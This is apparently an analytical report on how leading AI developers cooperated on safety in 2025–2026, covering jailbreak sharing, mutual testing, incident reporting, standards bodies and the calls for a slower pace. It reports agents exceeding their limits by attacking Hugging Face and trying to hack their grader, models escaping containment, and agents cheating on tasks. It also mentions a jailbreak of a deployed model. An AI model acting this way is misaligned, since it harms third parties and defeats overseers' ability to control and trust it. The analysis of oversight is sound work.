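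Earlier that year a jailbreak had become a political problem for one member, Anthropic. Its Claude Fable 5 model came off the market after Amazon reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, written a week later, could not establish how serious the flaw was, or whether the Trump administration had acted to protect national security or out of dislike for Anthropic. It cites a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were working on common measures for judging future jailbreaks. When the model returned, Anthropic published its own draft severity scale, developed with partner companies. A company that has seen a rival lose its main product this way has a good commercial reason to want an agreed definition of a serious flaw, even if it has little fear of a disaster.

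### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half. They looked for flattery, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm, and measured whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could examine the model underneath, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

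Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. The general chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks well.

The first of these results is relevant to the "safer in our hands" argument for racing. That argument is weaker if a test shows that a rival's models are about as safe as a developer's own. But the test would have to cover the models that the developer is racing against, and these tests covered models already on sale. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out (OpenAI, 2025).

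The exercise combined shared tests with a little outside inspection. It was somewhat embarrassing for the companies, but no one has identified any lost sales, and neither company had to show the other an unreleased model. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would be a much bigger concession, because a rival would see a model before its release and could find a fault that delayed it. Musk was still proposing this a year after the first exchange, which suggests that such testing had not become routine.

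Researchers from rival companies also write papers together. In July 2025, staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories of a paper on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They argued that people can read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, but that some ways of training would make it unreadable or misleading, and they asked developers to take this into account. The Forum issued a brief on the same subject in January 2026. Publishing this advice is easy, but following it could mean giving up a training method if the method improves a model while hiding its reasoning. A company's training choices would therefore be better evidence of its priorities than its researchers' signatures.

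### Did they warn each other in 2026?

OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event an industry channel ought to handle well. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Fladgate reports that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had confirmed that they, too, had failed to contain their models. All of them had signed the Forum's agreement, which covers models acting on their own.

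Members may have warned one another privately, but the order of events suggests that public disclosure did more to make companies search their records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that people learned of recent incidents from independent research and public statements by AI firms, victims and government testers. Reporting laws also fell short. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

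Two months before the break-in became public, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) published a brief that distinguishes voluntary sharing from formal incident reports. The Forum argues that companies need clearer rules and protections before they will share freely. The success of NASA's reporting system for pilots supports this. But American aviation also has independent investigators at the NTSB, and AI developers have asked for the protections without yet having equivalent investigators.

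Even a perfect exchange among six companies would miss some of the danger. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models, running on local computers, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

### How well do companies keep their promises?

Companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 promised, among other things, to share safety information with one another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average of 17%.

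These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company could guard its model weights very well and have good reason to say little about how, and the study acknowledges that some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. The study still shows that the promises were a weak basis for trust, because rivals had no better evidence than the public did.

In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve of the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul, using 65 criteria based on risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. So developers could have improved a good deal by copying from their competitors' published frameworks, and the rest of the shortfall came from precautions that no company had adopted.

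Independent tests show that safeguards have spread unevenly among developers. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use. Google had helped to found the Forum and had been party to its sharing agreement for sixteen months, yet its model had much weaker safeguards than those of two fellow members. Knowing how rivals protected their models evidently did not ensure that a company would adopt the same protections.

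Gray Swan, a security company that tests new models as they appear, publishes more recent ratings in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its figures come from Gray Swan and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | In the Forum? | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
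| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | No | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Yes | 62.8% |

Google's two models differ from each other more than OpenAI's differs from xAI's, so membership explains little of the difference in results. A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The rankings may still influence developers, because customers can read them and a company near the bottom cannot easily claim that its rivals are the dangerous ones.

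### A standards body of their own

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the body is modelled on the American organisation through which brokers and investment firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

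李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though those developers' models could come under the standards later if they crossed a set level of ability.

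This would be a stronger arrangement than the Forum, especially if the authority could penalise a member. But the companies had first wanted a framework involving the government. The White House considered one and drafted an order, which stalled when Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies to answer public worry.

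### Which motive fits best?

The next table places each activity on the cooperation scale from the start of the report and lists the motives, other than fear of disaster, that could explain it.

| Activity | Form of cooperation | Other motives that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and weaknesses | Sharing safety findings | Protection against copying and theft |
| Joint papers and research grants | Sharing safety findings, some common tests | Publicity |
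| The jailbreak scale | Common tests | Fear of regulation |
| The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | Common tests, some outside inspection | Publicity |
| The planned standards body | Common tests, outside inspection | Fear of regulation |

Fear of disaster is consistent with every row of the table. The Forum concentrates on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and mostly leaves aside the biased or offensive answers that routinely embarrass developers. A group that cared only about its image would probably have chosen different priorities.

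Government pressure explains the timing better than fear of catastrophe does. The Forum's founders announced it five days after promising the White House that they would create or join such a body. The jailbreak scale followed the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and the standards body followed the White House's request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 Congress had before it three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. But the incidents of 2026 frightened developers and governments in the same few months, so the dates can't show whether the companies acted from fear of catastrophe or fear of government action.

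Developers have publicly sought protection against copying by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so cheaply acquires many of its abilities. Google and OpenAI both published complaints about this on 12 February 2026. Anthropic followed on 23 February, the day the Forum issued its own brief. Meserole told Congress that a copied model has the original's abilities without its safeguards. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies tell one another, and said it would help most with distillation. The loss of safeguards is a real danger, but copying also takes customers from the company that paid to develop the original, so developers would want much the same protection even if they thought AI perfectly harmless.

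A desire for publicity poorly explains the private exchange of jailbreaks, which customers never see, but it better explains the published tests of 2025. The private exchange is therefore the most likely of these activities to come from fear of disaster. The best evidence would be a company warning a competitor about a flaw that it could have left the competitor to discover in public, because the company would have given up an advantage for the sake of safety. The Forum's confidentiality rules would keep any record of such a warning from outsiders.

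## Did the 2026 calls for a slower pace produce a joint slowdown?

A developer can share jailbreaks with its rivals without slowing its own work. In the second half of 2026, many people inside the companies began to ask for a slower pace of development, which would be a greater sacrifice.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They were concerned because the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to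 Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. This committed the two companies to very little, since the government would do the work and nobody had to slow down yet.

Two researchers then left Anthropic. Jon Benton said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, who resigned a few days before the company's chief executive published his own views, warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, in *From AI race to AI brakes*).

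Dario Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
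- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei shared nearly all of Coxon's diagnosis but did not promise to slow down alone. Outside evaluators show others what a company is doing, which may make a slowdown possible later, but a company can admit them without slowing down.

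### What did the others agree to?

Three of Amodei's main competitors supported him within about a day, but they did not all support the same thing. The table draws on Sharma, Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* and Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

| Leader | What he endorsed in September 2026 | What he said about speed |
|---|---|---|
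| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators, common limits, talks with China | Slower gains in capability, but no halt to training |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Outside evaluators with "employee-like access", shared standards | Slower progress than would be possible, but no stopping |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay as pointing to the "right path forward", and his own plan for a standards body | Details still to be worked out |
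| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right", and rivals testing one another's models before release | Nothing specific |

Altman gave the fullest reply. He said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a piece of work is safe, before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Older policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had dealt mainly with finished models, and he thought the industry needed to focus more on what happens while a model is being built. He accepted that safety cases and monitoring would slow OpenAI down and said they were worth the delay.

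None of the leaders of the four rival developers promised a particular speed or a date, and Altman and Amodei both said that progress would still be fast. The four set no common limit when they agreed to slow down. They agreed mainly that safety work should keep up with capability, which each company could interpret for itself. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called their agreement a rare moment and warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

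### Did an argument change their minds, or an accident?

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's accident, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

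OpenAI had disclosed the accident on 21 July. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself.

The arguments for slowing down were much older than the accident. Musk had already signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Hassabis warned in a July essay that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June before the accident became public, compared political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and collecting more than 1,200 signatures from competing companies probably took longer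 than that.

In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system might behave. By 2026, he thought models could teach them a lot about this. He believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

The accident still mattered, though it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei's concern was that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the internet. Somebody who rejected that forecast could treat the accident as one company's lapse. The accident seems to have persuaded people who already took the argument seriously and made it easier for them to say so in public.

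Fear of losing staff may also have helped. Amodei has said that recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices, so a letter from more than a thousand employees and two public resignations would have worried him even if he had not feared AI.

### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI's two-week pause in training Astra came before Amodei's essay, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, date a pause in training and testing to September. This may be the same pause that press reports placed in August.

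On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not going well enough by January.

At the same time, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, planned to move more than 100 others, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic's researchers must wait 14 days before using it to build future models, except for safety work. Amodei presented all of these measures as experiments that the company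 could change.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a contest where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks grow about 30% longer in six weeks. Anthropic therefore gave up some progress, but less than 30%, because it could keep improving its existing models during the delay.

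The timing made it easier for Anthropic to pause the general release of new models at the end of November. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, so customers could already buy the strongest public model. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September and said they had always meant to moderate the work, not stop it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay.

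The two companies delayed separately, in different months, and neither made its delay conditional on the other's. A rival can use such a delay to catch up or move ahead, which is why OpenAI wanted common standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader that slows down gains much more if its rival slows down as well.

#### Was AI advancing any more slowly?

METR found no sign of a slowdown by the autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

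These estimates came too early to show any effect of the delay that Anthropic announced at the end of November, but they show that the September statements had not quickly slowed the pace that prompted them. A developer can also advance faster while delaying individual models for safety work, if its researchers and their AI assistants are becoming more productive.

### Outsiders inside the companies

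Anthropic went furthest with Amodei's first step. On 15 October the company said that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model design remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow deletions, and METR can publicly object to a deletion without revealing what was removed.

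Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes them in detail. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Examine risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customers' data or the models' design |
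| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in its largest training run by reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and OpenAI must confirm what its employees say before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
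| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Examine models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Thezvi welcomed the work but said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it.

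In its announcement, OpenAI had called the agreements a first phase. It said that it was trying to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody had yet standardised the norms for such assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also points to political pressure. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord of September, and California sued the company that same week. California's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

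Commercial secrecy limited the evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a Reuters report cited by CNA, both companies had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Information that helps evaluators judge a model's dangers can also be a valuable trade secret. In the public version of its November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

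This makes evaluators less useful for building trust between rivals. They were supposed to let a company show that it was not secretly racing ahead. METR's first large finding about Anthropic was that the company's progress had accelerated. That gives competitors a reason to hurry unless they also learn that Anthropic is about to slow down. But METR works inside both companies, so the same people could eventually compare them.

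### When is it legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. A company may slow down by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law, even if their reason was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work.

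Amodei therefore asked the US government for an antitrust waiver that would let rivals discuss common limits. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before it began to reassure the public. They disagree less than these statements suggest, because a company needs nobody's permission to hire an auditor or publish a safety case, and Amodei said that only some kinds of coordination were legally difficult. An agreement about speed is the most difficult legally, because the companies compete on speed.

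Even public support for a slowdown carried a legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' statements supporting a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The companies had not yet agreed on any limit. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage conversations that might help rivals trust one another.

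When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle which safety information companies may exchange. It would probably not be enough to protect a joint decision to delay new products, because such a decision closely resembles what a cartel does.

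A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei proposes this approach in his second essay. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without corresponding improvements in safety.

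OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, at the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold.

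The two companies' positions had become quite close. Both wanted further progress to depend on safety, but neither named a figure for any threshold. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated much better when they knew exactly where the danger began. A legal threshold could help even if it didn't match the real point of danger, because companies would have a definite limit and a penalty for exceeding it.

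### Governments that want to win

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. When he signed the accord with AI executives on 29 September, he said there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). If a government believes this, it is in the kind of race Tan describes, where whoever comes second gets almost nothing and there is little reason to wait.

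The accord asks each company to set up controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from the auditors. None of these four layers of checks limits how fast a company may advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

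The government did leave some room for stronger measures. The accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Amodei welcomed their support for arrangements like his embedded evaluators. The Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and Actualno reports that Anthropic was preparing for this when Amodei published his second essay. He may have been writing partly for legislators who did not yet hold power.

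#### Asking a rival to slow down while holding it back

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety, but he also wants to stop China from overtaking the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions, including restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. According to Infobae, he compared a possible international speed limit on self-improving AI with the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles, and thought such a limit only just achievable.

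China's reaction was hostile. Alberto reports that it described the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the newspaper *Global Times*, which called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the governance of AI. The suspicion is understandable, because an American slowdown protected by chip controls would leave China behind. To Beijing, the plan could look like an offer to stop the race while the United States was ahead.

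Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to be careful, and that the chip controls make that lead last. But he also says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and on public models the gap was about three months in early December. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, the company could still sell the model and use it for safety research, so the wait would reduce the lead less than a full halt, which could use up most of a three-month lead. A government that expects the winner to take everything may not find this reassuring.

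The two governments did cooperate on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up during a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei praised it in a footnote to his second essay. Like airlines that share safety information, the two countries can cooperate in this way without giving up any progress.

### Is this safety or self-interest?

Some critics think the leading companies want rules to keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argued that rules written for developers who can afford many lawyers would let those developers shape the rules and close the market to newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had said a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would be able to shut it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported outside auditors but said a handful of organisations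 must not control the technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser, also quickly questioned Amodei's motives.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei was sincere and agreed that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had reportedly told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf concluded that nobody in such a position should decide how fast the industry may go.

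Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Its new shareholders, like its creditors, will expect it to keep growing.

Other companies had money at stake too. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic was already a major customer of Musk's data centres, so his support came from a supplier as well as a rival. Altman said on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling a sale that year "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. OpenAI's finance chief had already suggested 2027 as the earliest date, so the company gave up little by waiting.

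The details of Amodei's proposal answer some of these charges. He would apply the rules only to frontier developers and exempt smaller companies. Developers that complied could still be sued, and states could pass stricter laws, either of which could cost Anthropic money. The waiting period would restrain the company with the most capable model more than those behind it, because it would apply to that company first. The testing and auditing rules are more open to suspicion, since a rich company can meet them more easily than a new one trying to reach the frontier.

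Amodei also came to agree with part of Karpf's case. He wrote in November that people should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves without other controls, because one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. He wanted compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. He published this eleven days after the share sale, which he had no need to do if he only wanted good publicity before it.

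### Are the proposals too weak?

Other critics take the danger as seriously as Amodei does but think he has asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* cites safety experts who argued that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, so slower development of it would not satisfy them.

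Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of Amodei's five principles but doubted that they would have much effect. The major developers already test their models and invite others to do so, but it is harder to make a bad result change what a company does. A developer could also write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. In thezvi's view, the promise of employee-like access had already weakened at both Anthropic and OpenAI once the companies had to decide which secrets to show.

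Amodei told those who want a pause that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the world would lose its benefits, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's leaders made a similar pledge the same day, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

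Thezvi noticed that Amodei's first reason applies only to a pause that leaves some countries out, and wanted him to say whether he would support one that included every country. If Amodei would, he disagrees with advocates of a pause mostly about whether governments can arrange it. If he would not, the case for continuing rests on his confidence that Anthropic can build the technology safely. Thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei believed this or how the company would discover that it was wrong.
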